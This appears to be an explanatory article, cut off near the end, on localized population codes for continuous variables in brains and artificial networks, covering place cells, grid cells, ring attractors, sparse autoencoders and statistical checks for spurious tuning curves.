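# Whether Neural Networks Represent Continuous Variables with Localized, Overlapping Features

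## Localized codes and other ways to represent a continuous variable

A continuous variable can take any value within some range, such as an animal's position along a corridor or the angle of an edge in a picture. Brains and artificial neural networks both represent such variables in the joint activity of many units. The brain often uses a localized population code, in which each cell responds to a limited range of values, the ranges overlap, and the cells together specify the value. Place cells, which fire when an animal is in one particular part of its surroundings, are a well-known example.

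Researchers have reported units that look much like localized, overlapping features in recurrent networks, image classifiers and language models. How far the resemblance goes is less clear, because other codes could also represent a continuous variable. In addition, people who study large networks seldom read the units directly. They extract patterns with a second network trained for that purpose, and the extraction could in principle make a pattern look localized.

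### Basic terms

An artificial neural network consists of units called neurons, by loose analogy with the cells. Each neuron combines the numbers it receives, using weights set by training, and outputs a single number, its activation. The activations of *n* neurons at one moment form a vector, or point, in *n*-dimensional space, and this point moves as a variable changes.

Most language models are transformers, which process text as tokens (words or pieces of words). At each token position they keep a long vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to.

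The basic measurement is the tuning curve, which comes from neuroscience. *Tuning Curves, Neuronal Variability, and Sensory Coding* (Butts and Goldman, 2006) defines it as a plot of a neuron's average firing rate against some property of the stimulus. For an artificial neuron, average activation replaces firing rate. The range of values to which the unit responds is its receptive field. When overlapping receptive fields cover the whole range of a variable, they tile it. *How Behavioral Constraints May Determine Optimal Sensory Representations* (Salinas, 2006) reports that two shapes of tuning curve are common in sensory neurons: unimodal curves, which have one peak, and monotonic curves, which only rise or only fall.

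Researchers use two tools to analyze whole activation vectors: probes and principal component analysis (PCA). A probe is a simple model, often a weighted sum, trained to predict a variable from a network's activations. PCA finds the directions along which the activations vary most, so researchers can plot vectors with thousands of dimensions in two or three. In these plots, the activations often trace a curve as the variable changes, and researchers call this curve a feature manifold.

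Individual coordinates of the residual stream rarely mean anything a person could name. Researchers therefore look for features, patterns in the activations that they treat as single units of meaning, and the usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE). In the form that Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, use, the autoencoder turns an activation vector $x$ into a much longer list $z = \mathrm{ReLU}(xW)$, where ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. It then rebuilds the original as $zD$. Each row of the matrix $D$ is one feature's direction, and the matching entry of $z$ is that feature's activation. Training adjusts $W$ and $D$ to minimise

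$$\|x - zD\|^2 + \lambda R(z).$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, such as the sum of the activations in $z$, weighted by $\lambda$. Some versions instead cap the number of active features. Either way, only a few features in a large dictionary are active at once. No term in this loss depends on whether two features represent neighbouring values of the same variable.

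### Four ways to encode a number from 0 to 100

Suppose that a network has to hold a whole number between 0 and 100, and that its activations are somewhat noisy.

The simplest scheme uses a vector that always points in the same direction and grows longer as the number increases. This monotonic code takes one dimension, and a probe can read it with a single weight. Its weakness is a trade-off between range and resolution. If noise requires a gap of δ between neighbouring numbers, then 100 must lie 100δ from zero. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) describe this problem in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, a study of how Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku counts the characters on a line. They argue that with about 150 counts on one ray, either the vectors for large counts become enormous or adjacent counts blur together. Transformers make the problem worse by rescaling their vectors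 to a standard length between operations. After rescaling, the whole ray covers an arc of at most 180 degrees, however long it was.

They also point to a computational disadvantage of representing each value as a single number. To find out whether a line is nearly full, the model has to compare the current count with the line's width. If each is a single number, the natural operation in a transformer is to multiply them, and the product keeps rising instead of peaking when they match. With two or more dimensions, the model can rotate one representation to line up with the other, so that the result peaks at a match.

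At the opposite extreme, each value could have its own unit. *Neural tuning and representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Wei, 2021) calls this a labeled-line code. It needs 101 units for the whole numbers from 0 to 100, and another 100 for every further 100 numbers. It distinguishes every whole number but can't resolve differences smaller than one. The code also doesn't represent how close two numbers are. If each unit switches between 0 and 1, the vectors for any two different numbers are exactly √2 apart, so 42 is as far from 43 as it is from 90. Gurnee and colleagues consider this arrangement inefficient and not robust to noise in the model's estimate.

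A periodic code needs far fewer units. Each unit responds at regular intervals, as the brain's grid cells do along an animal's path. Ordinary decimal notation works this way. Ten units for the ones digit and ten for the tens digit cover 0 to 99, and one more unit reaches 100. Three groups of units that register the remainders after division by 3, 5 and 7 cover 0 to 104 with only fifteen units, because no two numbers in that range share all three remainders. Adding a group adds a few units but multiplies the range. However, small errors can have large effects. The number 42 leaves remainders 0, 2 and 0, and misreading the 2 as a 3 gives 63.

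Periodic units occur in language models, or at least among the features that SAEs extract from them. Bhalla and colleagues trained several kinds of SAE on Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, and looked at features that respond to years. Most of the SAEs had some features for the last digit, each active for one year in every ten, and others that represented the decade.

The remaining scheme is the localized population code, which uses overlapping bumps. Each unit responds most to a preferred value and less as the variable moves away from it. *Inference and Computation with Population Codes* (Pouget, Dayan and Zemel, 2003) presents evenly spaced, bell-shaped tuning curves as the usual model of how cells in the visual cortex encode the orientation of a bar. Very broad curves can work with very few cells. The cricket senses the direction of an air current, and so of an approaching predator,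 with four neurons whose preferred directions are 90° apart. Their noisy activity is enough to estimate the direction to within a few degrees. A localized code therefore uses more dimensions than a single direction but fewer than one unit per value. Covering a wider range takes more units, though the activity vectors need not grow in magnitude. Resolution depends on the width of the bumps and the noise.

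### Reading 42 from ten overlapping units

Give ten units preferred values, or centres, at 5, 15, 25 and so on up to 95. Each has a Gaussian tuning curve of width 10, so the unit with centre $c_i$ responds to the value $x$ with

$$f_i(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{(x-c_i)^2}{2 \cdot 10^2}\right).$$

For $x = 42$ the responses are these:

| Centre | Response | Centre × response |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
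| 15 | 0.026 | 0.39 |
| 25 | 0.236 | 5.89 |
| 35 | 0.783 | 27.39 |
| 45 | 0.956 | 43.02 |
| 55 | 0.430 | 23.63 |
| 65 | 0.071 | 4.62 |
| 75 | 0.004 | 0.32 |
| 85 | 0.000 | 0.01 |
| 95 | 0.000 | 0.00 |
| Sum | 2.507 | 105.28 |

A single unit's response can't identify the value. The unit at 45 gives 0.956 for both 42 and 48. Its neighbours remove the ambiguity, since the unit at 35 responds more strongly to 42 than to 48. A simple way to use all ten units is to average their centres, weighting each by its response. This gives 105.28 / 2.507 = 42.0, even though no unit has its centre at 42.

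Wu, Nakahara and colleagues call this the center of mass method in *Population Decoding Based on an Unfaithful Model*. It requires no knowledge of the tuning curves beyond their centres, but its error is large when responses are noisy, because a stray response from a distant unit can shift the average substantially. If noise adds 0.1 to the unit at 95, the estimate for 42 rises to 44. In their simulations, Wu and colleagues therefore ignored units more than three tuning widths from the true value. Even then, the method did worse than maximum likelihood, which chooses the value most likely to have produced the observed responses. The average also fails near the ends of the range. For example, the estimate for 2 is 9, because there are no centres below 5 to balance those above.

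The unit at 45 is the most active in the table, but it is nearly useless for telling 42 from 43. Its response changes by only about 0.02 between the two values, while the responses of the units at 35 and 55 each change by about 0.06, because 42 falls on the steep flanks of their tuning curves. Butts and Goldman found that the most informative part of a tuning curve depends on the noise. When noise is low, a neuron is most informative about values on its flanks, where a small change in the value produces a detectable change in response. High noise hides these small changes, so the neuron is then most informative about values near its peak, where its response still stands out from the background.

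How wide should the bumps be? The standard measure of local precision is Fisher information, which for independent Gaussian noise of unit variance is the sum of the squared slopes of all the tuning curves:

$$J(x) = \sum_i f_i'(x)^2.$$

Kriegeskorte and Wei work out the effect of doubling the width of the bumps. Twice as many units respond to any given value, but every slope halves and every squared slope falls to a quarter, so the sum of the squared slopes halves. Narrower bumps are therefore better for a one-dimensional variable. For a position on a plane, the two effects cancel, so width makes no difference. But the bumps still have to cover the range. With the same ten centres and a width of 1, the value 40 would lie five widths from the nearest centre and produce almost no response.

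Fisher information measures only how easily neighbouring values can be told apart, so it also misses occasional large errors. *Superlinear Precision and Memory in Simple Population Codes* (2020) shows that when neurons fire sparsely, a code with the best possible Fisher information can have a poor average squared error, because noise now and then puts the estimate far from the true value. A very narrow bump is prone to such errors because if the one or two units that should respond stay silent, no other unit indicates even roughly where the value lies.

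### Decodable, curved and localized

Studies of neural networks claim that a continuous variable can be decoded, that it lies on a curve, or that localized units represent it. These claims are easy to confuse, and the last is the strongest. If units with overlapping, localized responses cover the variable's range, their activations trace a curve and a decoder can read a value such as 42. But finding a curve or decoding the value does not show that the units are localized.

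A good linear probe score cannot distinguish the codes above, because some version of each can be decoded linearly. *Linear Readout of Neural Manifolds with Continuous Variables* (Slatton, Chou and Chung, 2026) states the condition for a linear probe: one fixed set of weights must bring the weighted sum of activations within some tolerance of the right value for every response. The single direction needs only one weight. With a unit per value, the weights are the values themselves. The decimal version of the periodic code is decoded as ten times the tens digit plus the ones digit. For the ten bumps, the weights are the centres divided by 2.507, because the total response stays close to that number except near the ends.

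A probe's success can mean even less when the activations have many dimensions. Slatton and colleagues note that if there are no more points than dimensions, and the points are linearly independent, some set of weights will match them to any labels. A residual stream has thousands of dimensions, so a probe could fit the average activations of 101 numbers even if the numbers were shuffled. Testing the probe on new examples guards against this, but doesn't establish what form the code takes. Gurnee and colleagues could predict the character count from Claude 3.5 Haiku's residual stream with an R² of 0.985, where 1 would be perfect, but they found that the counts did not lie along a single line.

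A curve is better evidence about form, but it also doesn't show that the units are localized. If one unit responds to the number $n$ with $n/100$ and another with $(n/100)^2$, their responses trace a parabola when plotted against each other, but both are monotonic. If two units instead respond with the sine and cosine of an angle, the points form a circle, but each unit's response rises and falls smoothly over the whole cycle rather than being confined to a small part of it.

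Kriegeskorte and Wei give the general reason, which is that different tuning curves can produce the same geometry. The tuning curves determine all the distances between the responses to different values, but those distances are compatible with other tuning curves. If we replace the units at 35 and 45 from the example with their sum and difference, each divided by √2, every distance stays the same because the change is a rotation and a reflection. A probe with suitably adjusted weights does exactly as well, and PCA would draw the same curve. But the difference unit is positive for numbers below 40 and negative for numbers above 40. Mixing all ten units in this way can remove the bumps, leaving units that respond across the entire range.

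Showing that a code is localized requires specifying the units and measuring their tuning curves. Neurons are a natural choice of unit because the network applies its nonlinearity to each one separately, whereas features are directions learned by the SAE. Bhalla and colleagues point out that an SAE can represent a curve in two ways. A small group of features can span the space that contains the curve, with all of them active wherever the value lies, or a larger number of features can tile the curve, with each active on its own stretch. Both can reconstruct the activations accurately, so bump-shaped tuning curves among the features are weaker evidence about the network than the same curves among its neurons would be.

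## Place cells, grid cells and attractor networks in the brain

Neuroscientists record brain cells directly, with electrodes or microscopes, so a bump in a cell's tuning curve is a property of the cell, not of a dictionary trained afterwards. This makes the brain the clearest reference case for artificial networks. Its best-known codes for continuous variables represent where an animal is and which way it faces. In mammals, these codes are found in and around the hippocampus.

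### Place cells

O'Keefe and Dostrovsky (1971), in *The hippocampus as a spatial map*, reported the first place cells, on evidence that was slight by later standards. They recorded 76 units in the hippocampus of 23 rats while each rat moved about on a platform of 24 by 36 cm. Eight units fired only or mostly when the rat was in one part of the platform and facing a particular way. Four of the eight also needed a further stimulus. The clearest example fired only if an experimenter was also holding the rat by the shoulders. Of the other units, 21 fired during movements such as sniffing or walking, and 31 had no consistent trigger that the experimenters could find.

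They then looked for the cue behind each preference by rotating the platform, switching off noisy machines and darkening part of the view. Few of these changes had any effect, although the clearest unit stopped responding when the lights went out. They suspected that each cell relied on several cues, any of which was enough. They also proposed that if the cells for one orientation are active and a movement signal arrives, the wiring of the hippocampus should tend to activate the cells for the next orientation. The attractor models described below work in much the same way.

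According to *Hippocampal Remapping and Its Entorhinal Origin*, a place cell typically has one or two regions of high firing, called place fields. These can lie anywhere in the environment and usually stay in the same place as long as the environment doesn't change. Different cells have fields in different places, so together they form a localized population code for position.

Other cells represent related variables. A head-direction cell fires when the animal faces the cell's preferred compass direction, wherever the animal is. A boundary vector cell fires when a wall or edge lies at a particular distance and direction from the animal. *Brain and Immune System Part II* dates the discovery of head-direction cells to 1990 and of boundary vector cells to 2000. Both kinds are localized in the sense used here, though the variable is an angle for head-direction cells and the position of a boundary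 for boundary vector cells.

### Grid cells

Unlike place cells, grid cells fire at many regularly spaced locations. Hafting, Fyhn and colleagues (2005), in *Microstructure of a spatial map in the entorhinal cortex*, recorded 211 cells in 14 rats from the entorhinal cortex, which sends signals to the hippocampus. Earlier work had shown that cells there fire in several separate places. The new recordings, made in larger enclosures, including a circular one two metres across, showed that each cell's firing fields lay at the corners of equilateral triangles that covered the whole floor. The average distance between neighbouring fields ranged from 39 to 73 cm across cells, but within a single cell the distance had a standard deviation of only about 3 cm. When the experimenters enlarged the enclosure, the cells gained fields at the same density.

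Cells close together in the brain had grids with nearly the same spacing and orientation, but they differed in phase, the position of the fields within the repeating pattern. The phases of neighbouring cells were spread evenly and in no order, so a handful of cells at one electrode together covered the entire floor. The spacing was wider deeper in the cortex. Researchers call a group of grid cells with a common spacing and orientation a module.

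Hafting and colleagues also tested what holds the grid in place. When they rotated a card on the wall by 90 degrees, the grids of all 24 cells they were recording rotated with it. When they left rats in total darkness for 30 minutes, the grids of 33 cells kept their spacing, although in most of them the fields blurred or shifted a little. Landmarks therefore determine how the grid lines up with the room, but the grid doesn't depend on seeing them. A likely explanation is path integration, in which an animal keeps track of its position by adding up its own movements. (Some recurrent networks trained to do the same task also develop grid-like units.)

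### What a periodic code gains and loses

A place cell with a single field gives a rough position by itself, but a grid cell's firing is equally compatible with every corner of its grid. Position becomes unambiguous only when modules with different spacings are combined.

The remainder code in the previous section worked in the same way. Suppose three modules have periods of 3, 4 and 5 steps along a line, and each module has one unit for each phase, for a total of 12 units. Position 42 has phases 0, 2 and 2, which are its remainders after division by 3, 4 and 5. Each position from 0 to 59 has a different combination of phases, so the 12 units can distinguish 60 positions, while a code with one unit per position would need 60 units.

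As before, the drawback is a large error in position when one module is wrong. The table shows the position that results if one of the phases for 42 goes up by one step and the others stay correct.

| Module | Correct phase | Phase after error | Position read | Distance from 42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period 3 | 0 | 1 | 22 | 20 |
| Period 4 | 2 | 3 | 27 | 15 |
| Period 5 | 2 | 3 | 18 | 24 |

The errors are large because the two correct modules are consistent with only a few widely separated positions. For instance, if the phases for periods 4 and 5 are correct, the only candidates are 2, 22 and 42. If each position instead has its own unit, mistaking a unit for its neighbour moves the estimate by a single step.

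The periodic code tolerates small errors that shift every module equally. If all three phases go up by one, they become 1, 3 and 3, which is the code for 43, only one position off. Errors in position can be large when the phases shift by different amounts.

Using less of the range also gives some protection against error. Suppose the animal stays within positions 0 to 11. Position 7 has phases 1, 3 and 2, and misreading the last as 3 gives position 43, which is outside that range. So does any other error in a single module, so a decoder could detect the mistake, though not always correct it. But the code then uses 12 units for 12 positions, which is no fewer than giving each position its own unit. Real grids have continuous phases in two dimensions, and their spacings needn't be whole numbers, but they face the same trade-off between range and protection from error.

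### How wide a place field should be

The main choice in a localized code is the width of the fields. Kriegeskorte and Wei report that narrow fields are better on a line and that width makes no difference on a plane. Both results are cases of a general rule that Zhang and Sejnowski (1999) derived in *Neuronal Tuning* for variables with any number of dimensions.

In $D$ dimensions, a bump of width $\sigma$ covers a region whose size is proportional to $\sigma^D$, so the number of units that respond to any one value grows in the same proportion. Each squared slope still shrinks as $1/\sigma^2$, whatever the dimension. Multiplying the two gives the Fisher information:

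$$J \propto \sigma^{D-2}.$$

In three dimensions, doubling the tuning width makes eight times as many units respond and cuts each squared slope to a quarter, so the information doubles. By this measure, wide tuning is better for encoding the three-dimensional position of an animal that flies or swims, while narrow tuning is better for one-dimensional variables such as heading or the number of objects in view, for which some neurons also have a preferred value.

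Zhang and Sejnowski showed that the rule does not depend on the exact shape of the tuning curves or on the statistics of the spikes, and that it holds for some kinds of correlated noise, but not all. Pouget and colleagues (1999), in *Narrow vs Wide Tuning Curves*, concluded that neither narrow nor wide tuning is better in general, because the better width depends critically on how noise is correlated across cells. It is therefore hard to tell whether a network's broad or narrow tuning curves are a sign of good design without knowing the dimension of the variable and the structure of the noise.

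### A ring of cells that holds a heading

Tuning curves describe what cells respond to but not how they keep responding in the dark. The leading explanation is a continuous attractor network, a recurrent network whose connections hold activity at any one of a continuous family of stable states. The simplest kind represents heading. Picture $N$ cells arranged in a circle by preferred direction, with $\theta_i$ the preferred direction of cell $i$ and $r_i$ its firing rate. A standard form of the ring attractor is

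$$\tau \frac{dr_i}{dt} = -r_i + \Big[\, b + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} W(\theta_i-\theta_j)\, r_j + I_i(t)\Big]_+ .$$

The time constant $\tau$ sets how fast a cell responds. The first term on the right makes the cell's firing rate decay. The brackets contain a constant drive $b$, the input from all the other cells and any outside input $I_i$, such as a signal from a landmark. The plus sign means a negative total counts as zero. The weight $W$ depends only on the angle between two cells' preferred directions.

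Set $b = 1$, switch off the outside input and choose $W(\varphi) = 4\cos\varphi - 2$. Cells within 60 degrees of each other then excite each other, and cells further apart inhibit each other. With many cells, one steady state is a bump centred on some direction $\psi$:

$$r_i = 1.57 \max\big(0, \cos(\theta_i - \psi)\big).$$

The bump sustains itself because each cell's total input keeps it at its present rate. The average rate around the ring is 0.5, so the uniform part of the inhibition is −2 × 0.5 = −1, which cancels the constant drive. This leaves the input from the cosine part of the weights, $1.57\cos(\theta_i-\psi)$. Cells near the centre receive exactly the input that maintains their rate, and cells on the far side of the ring receive negative input and stay silent. Without the local excitation the bump would fade. The broad inhibition stops it from spreading around the whole ring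 and prevents a second bump from forming.

The calculation does not depend on $\psi$, so the bump can rest at any heading. If the bump becomes too strong, inhibition rises and brings it back to its usual size. If something pushes it sideways, it stays at the new position, which is just as stable. A ring attractor can therefore hold a heading without input, but noise makes that heading drift.

When the animal turns, the bump must move with it. This requires adding an asymmetric term, $4\tau v\sin\varphi$, to the weights, where $v$ is the speed of turning. The term gives cells just ahead of the bump more excitation and cells just behind it less. For slow turns, the bump moves at speed $v$, so its position is the sum of all the turns so far. The movement signal must be well calibrated, because if it is 10 percent too weak, one full turn in the dark leaves the bump 36 degrees short.

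Because real synapses don't change strength with every turn, models use two extra groups of cells whose connections are offset to opposite sides. A turning signal makes one group more active. *Coordination through Inhibition* (2021) calls the local excitation and global inhibition a stabilization circuit and the offset connections a shifter circuit.

The model makes several predictions that recordings can test. Activity should persist when input stops. After a disturbance, the bump should regain its size and shape, though not necessarily its position. Pairs of cells should keep the same correlations in every setting, because the connections determine which cells fire together. Each of these effects could have other causes. For example, a slow process inside individual cells might keep them firing, and cells that share an input will be correlated whether or not they are connected. The evidence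 for an attractor is strongest when several of these effects occur together and experimenters can disturb the activity directly.

### The fly's compass

*Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables* notes that nobody has been able to measure the pattern of connections between head-direction cells in mammals, but the fruit fly allows that kind of experiment. The fly has a group of compass neurons, called E-PG neurons, whose branches divide a doughnut-shaped part of its brain into wedges. Neighbouring wedges represent neighbouring headings, so the model's ring has a physical counterpart and the bump of activity is visible under a microscope.

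In *Ring attractor dynamics in the Drosophila central brain*, Kim, Rouault and colleagues (2017) held flies by the head and let them beat their wings inside a ring of lights that turned as the fly tried to turn. The flies' compass neurons carried a protein that glows when a cell is active. A single bump of activity, about 90 degrees wide, followed the fly's heading relative to the scene. The bump persisted in darkness but seldom followed the fly's turns. Turner-Evans and colleagues (2017) describe earlier work in which it did follow the turns of tethered walking flies in the dark. Kim and colleagues suggest that tethering deprives a flying animal of feedback from its halteres, the small organs that sense rotation. If so, the circuit could still hold a heading but lack the signal needed to update it.

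They then used a laser to create a bump at a position that no heading had produced. The compass neurons also carried a light-sensitive protein, so aiming the laser at one part of the ring made the cells there fire. As the new bump grew, the old one faded and disappeared. After they turned the laser off, the new bump settled at the size that a visual scene normally produces, and it either stayed in place for several seconds or drifted slowly away. The bump recovered its normal size without returning to its old position, as the equation predicts.

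In the dark, the bump moved gradually around the ring, which suggests that neighbouring cells excite each other. Simple competition between cells could also explain why there is only one bump, but then the bump should sometimes vanish and reappear at a distant point. The cells do seem to compete through the circuit, because when the laser stimulated two places at once, enough power at one always suppressed activity at the other.

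Kim and colleagues also compared two patterns of connection. One was a cosine spread over the whole ring, as in the worked example, and the other combined narrow excitation with flat inhibition. A bump needs stronger input to jump farther in the cosine model, but not in the narrow one. The laser power needed for jumps of 90 and 180 degrees did not differ significantly, which fits the narrow model. This null result would be weak evidence by itself, but the input strength needed for a jump also matched the narrow model and was below what the cosine model required.

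Maps of the fly's wiring have since revealed likely sources of both ingredients. *Estimating orientation in natural scenes* describes recurrent connections among the compass neurons that probably maintain the bump, and two other cell types that inhibit these neurons.

The laser experiment is a causal test of the circuit, since changing the activity of these neurons changed the state of the network. The artificial bump did not significantly disturb the fly's behaviour, so the experiment does not show what the fly uses the code for.

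### The torus in grid-cell activity

The attractor model predicts that the joint activity of a module of grid cells stays on a torus, the surface of a doughnut, wherever the animal is and whatever it is doing. The shape is a torus because a cell's phase has two coordinates, and each returns to its starting value when the animal moves one full spacing along the corresponding direction of the grid.

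In *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells*, Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues (2022) tested this in three rats, using probes that recorded hundreds of cells at once. They identified six modules of grid cells. For each module, they treated the firing rates of all its cells at a given moment as a point, used PCA to reduce the points to six dimensions and examined the shape the points formed.

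Their method, persistent cohomology, places a ball around every data point and slowly enlarges the balls until they merge. Holes appear in the merged shape and later close. Holes that last over a wide range of ball sizes reflect the real shape of the data, while short-lived ones are usually accidents of sampling. A torus should have one connected piece, two separate loops and one enclosed cavity. All six modules had these features while the rats foraged in an open box, and each feature lasted longer than anything in 1,000 shuffled versions of the data.

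Cells also kept roughly the same positions on the torus in different settings. Gardner and colleagues moved the rats to a raised track shaped like a wagon wheel, which distorted the grids of individual cells, but the place on the torus where a cell fired moved by only about 32 degrees on average, compared with 136 degrees when they shuffled the cells. During sleep, when a rat sees no landmarks, they found the torus in five of six modules in rapid-eye-movement sleep and four of six in slow-wave sleep. The module that lost it in both stages was one of the smaller ones, with 72 cells. The other module without a torus in slow-wave sleep did show one when they analysed only cells that fire in bursts.

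Feedforward networks, in which signals pass through without returning, can also produce a torus, so a torus alone does not prove that there is an attractor. The evidence from sleep is stronger, because place cells change their correlations between wakefulness and sleep, and a grid driven by such inputs should change as well. Gardner and colleagues therefore favour recurrent connections, although they do not rule out feedforward mechanisms working alongside them. *Uncovering 2-D toroidal representations in grid cell ensemble activity during 1-D behavior* reports a torus in mice running on a wheel with their heads fixed, so the two-dimensional shape did not come from two-dimensional movement.

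Two later papers complicate the interpretation. di Sarra, Jha and Roudi (2025), in *The role of oscillations in grid cells' toroidal topology*, analysed real recordings and a simple model and found that rhythmic brain activity is key to making the torus appear. Benas, Fernandez and Kropff (2024), in *Modeled grid cells aligned by a flexible attractor*, object that a two-dimensional attractor is complicated to build and too rigid to allow the imperfect grids found in experiments.

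When Gardner and colleagues also plotted each grid cell's firing against position on the torus instead of position in the room, nearly all the cells had a single field. A grid cell is periodic in the animal's position but localized in phase, which is position on the torus. Within a module, the cells tile the torus just as head-direction cells tile the circle of headings. Whether a unit counts as localized can therefore depend on which variable its activity is plotted against. Someone who plotted the activity of a unit in an artificial network only against position might see a repeating pattern and miss a localized code for phase.

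### Place cells in large spaces

The standard description of a place cell as having one compact firing field comes partly from recording in small enclosures. Park, Dvorak and Fenton (2011), in *Ensemble Place Codes in Hippocampus*, recorded rats in a standard cylinder 76 cm across and in a larger box measuring 1.8 by 1.4 metres. In the box, place cells in three parts of the hippocampus had several fields each.

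In *Multiscale representation of very large environments in the hippocampus of flying bats*, Eliav, Maimon and colleagues (2021) recorded hippocampal cells in bats flying along a 200-metre tunnel. Place fields ranged from 0.6 to 32 metres in size. Single cells had multiple fields, and a cell's largest field could be up to 20 times the size of its smallest.

A cell of this sort fires in several places, so its activity alone doesn't identify the animal's position, but its fields don't repeat at regular intervals as a grid cell's do. Position can still be decoded from the population because a different set of cells is active in each place. Having fields of different sizes may even help, since large fields can rule out distant positions and small ones can distinguish nearby positions. A test for similar units in artificial networks would reject many real place cells if it accepted only units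 with a single peak.

Why would a cell have fields of such varied number and size? Mainali, Azeredo da Silveira and Burak describe place fields as thresholded random functions. On this account, the input to a cell varies smoothly but randomly with position, and the cell fires only where the input is high enough:

$$f(x) = \big[g(x) - \theta\big]_+ .$$

Here $g$ is the random input and $\theta$ is the threshold. As an invented example, suppose $g$ is a Gaussian random function with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, its values at two points $d$ metres apart have a correlation of $e^{-d^2/2}$, and the threshold is 2. The input is then above threshold along 2.3 percent of the track. It rises through the threshold $e^{-2}/2\pi \approx 0.022$ times per metre, or about once every 46 metres, and the resulting fields are about a metre wide on average. The peaks exceed the threshold by different amounts,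 so the fields of one cell differ in width.

In a 200-metre tunnel, such a cell has four or five fields on average, scattered irregularly. On a two-metre track, only about one cell in fifteen has a field, and nearly all of those cells have just one. So the same rule produces single fields in small enclosures and multiple fields in large spaces, with no change in the cells.

In this example, a large enough population would cover the whole track with overlapping fields even though nothing had arranged them. The threshold creates these fields by reducing a function that varies everywhere to a few separate patches. ReLU, which many artificial neurons and the SAEs described earlier use, is the same kind of threshold. Localized, overlapping responses alone are therefore not evidence of an attractor, or of training that placed the bumps where they are.

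## How a localized code is tested for

The usual evidence for a localized code is a plot of tuning curves in which each unit has a bump and the bumps together cover the variable's range. Noise or a convenient choice of axes can also produce such a plot. Other mistakes come from misreading the shape of the curves or the results of PCA, or from assuming that a network uses a variable because it can be decoded. Neuroscientists developed several of the checks for these errors to analyze recordings from animals, and most of them also work for artificial networks.

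### Sorting noise by its peak

Suppose 500 units respond to 20 positions along a track with only random noise, which has a standard deviation of 1. A heat map with one row per unit, sorted by the position where each unit responds most, will show a bright diagonal band because the sorting puts every unit's largest response on the diagonal. The largest of 20 such random numbers averages 1.87, while the rest of the map averages about −0.1. Smoothing the responses, a common step, widens the band until it looks like a row of overlapping receptive fields.

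The remedy is to take the order from one half of the data and plot the other half. A band produced by real tuning remains, but one produced by noise disappears, because the noise in the second half is unrelated to the order and averages to zero along the diagonal.

*Neuronal activation sequences in lateral prefrontal cortex encode visuospatial working memory* notes that sorting can produce sequences in random data, and reports that its bands do not appear in shuffled data. *Dissociated sequential activity and stimulus encoding in the dorsomedial striatum* describes a stricter check, on rats that had to remember something for 1, 5 or 10 seconds. When the experimenters shifted each cell's spikes by random times, the order of the peaks in 10-second trials no longer correlated with the order in 5-second trials. In *Minute-scale oscillatory sequences in medial entorhinal cortex*, cells sorted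 by an order computed from 500 seconds of one mouse's recording also showed sequences in the rest of the session.

Choosing the most selective units from a large population inflates their apparent selectivity in the same way. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) looked for single neurons in language models that respond to one concept, such as Paris. It measured selectivity by d′, the difference between a neuron's average responses to two groups of inputs, divided by the spread of those responses. In one representative model, d′ was about 6 on the data used to pick the neurons and about 2 on new data. For language models, the two halves of the data should also come from different documents, since tokens from the same passage share much of the same context.

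A band that survives shows only that each unit's highest point is stable. If every unit has a fixed random response to each of the 20 positions, the band survives at its full height of 1.87, although no unit is localized. Each unit's second-highest response averages 1.41, not far below the peak. These other peaks are visible in individual tuning curves but not in the heat map, because they fall in different places for different units.

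### Peaks inside the range

Checking tuning curves on held-out data cannot rule out a monotonic code, because a rising curve is as reproducible as a bump. In a heat map sorted by peak, rising units all peak at the top of the range and falling units at the bottom, so they form two blocks at the corners with no diagonal between them. A unit that responds only to the first value is narrowly tuned, but it may be detecting an event, such as the start of a line, and it does not cover the other values. In a tiling, peaks lie throughout the interior of the range. Testing a wider range of values also helps where possible, since a unit that seems to keep rising up to 100 may peak at 130.

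A common shortcut is to fit a parabola to each tuning curve and call the unit bell-shaped if the parabola peaks inside the range. Curves that only level off can also pass this test. The function $1 - e^{-n/5}$ never stops rising, but the parabola that fits it best over the whole numbers from 1 to 40 peaks at about 27. That parabola also fits much better than a straight line, with an R² of 0.88 against 0.56. A safer test is whether the response falls clearly on both sides of the peak.

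Ranking units by their linear correlation with the variable can miss localized tuning, because a unit whose response is a symmetrical bump in the middle of the range has a correlation of zero. When Wu and colleagues ranked number-tuned neurons this way, the top-ranked ones were all monotonic.

### Shuffled labels, random directions and untrained networks

The number of bumps to expect from a network that represents nothing of interest depends on the baseline, because each of the three usual baselines removes something different.

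Shuffling the labels provides a baseline by breaking the link between activations and the variable. Wu and colleagues trained probes to predict the latitude and longitude of 45 cities from the activations of 17 language models. On held-out cities, R² ranged from roughly 0.43 to 0.68 across the models, and it was near zero with shuffled labels. For tuning curves, the baseline has to repeat the whole procedure on the shuffled data, including the choice of units, or it will omit the error that selection causes.

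An ordinary shuffle destroys the activity's smoothness as well as its alignment with the variable, so activity that merely changes slowly may pass the test. A circular shuffle slides the activity along by a random amount and joins the ends, which keeps it smooth but misaligns it with the variable. In *Hippocampal sequences represent working memory and implicit timing*, a peak counts only if it exceeds the 95th percentile of 2,000 circular shuffles and the cell responds reliably across trials. The reliability requirement matters because the threshold alone would pass about one noise unit in twenty, or about 500 neurons in a layer of 10,000 that were all noise.

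Comparing the chosen units with random directions tests whether the units are special. If activations lie on a circle, every direction in its plane has a cosine tuning curve, and a ReLU turns that curve into a bump covering half the circle. The bumps from ten random directions would together cover the whole circle 98 percent of the time. Overlapping bumps are therefore not enough to show a localized code, and the chosen units' bumps should be narrower or more evenly spaced than those from random directions through the same activations.

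Comparing a trained network with an untrained one, which has the same architecture but random weights, shows what training added. Even a network with random weights tends to give similar inputs similar activations, and thresholding those activations can produce bumps, as in the random-function account of place fields. If the bumps are equally good in both networks, training did not create them, though it may have changed how later layers use them.

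The raw input can also serve as a baseline. Slatton and colleagues estimated how many dimensions a linear readout needs to recover the size or position of an object in a picture. The estimate was lower for an intermediate visual area of the macaque brain than for the pixels, and lower still for a later area. Showing only that position can be decoded from the later area would have shown less, because the pixels already contain that information.

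### The choice of axes

Take four units, each of which responds with 1 to its own position and 0 to the other three. This is a perfectly localized code. Now rotate the activations by a normalized Hadamard matrix, a matrix whose entries here are all 0.5 or −0.5:

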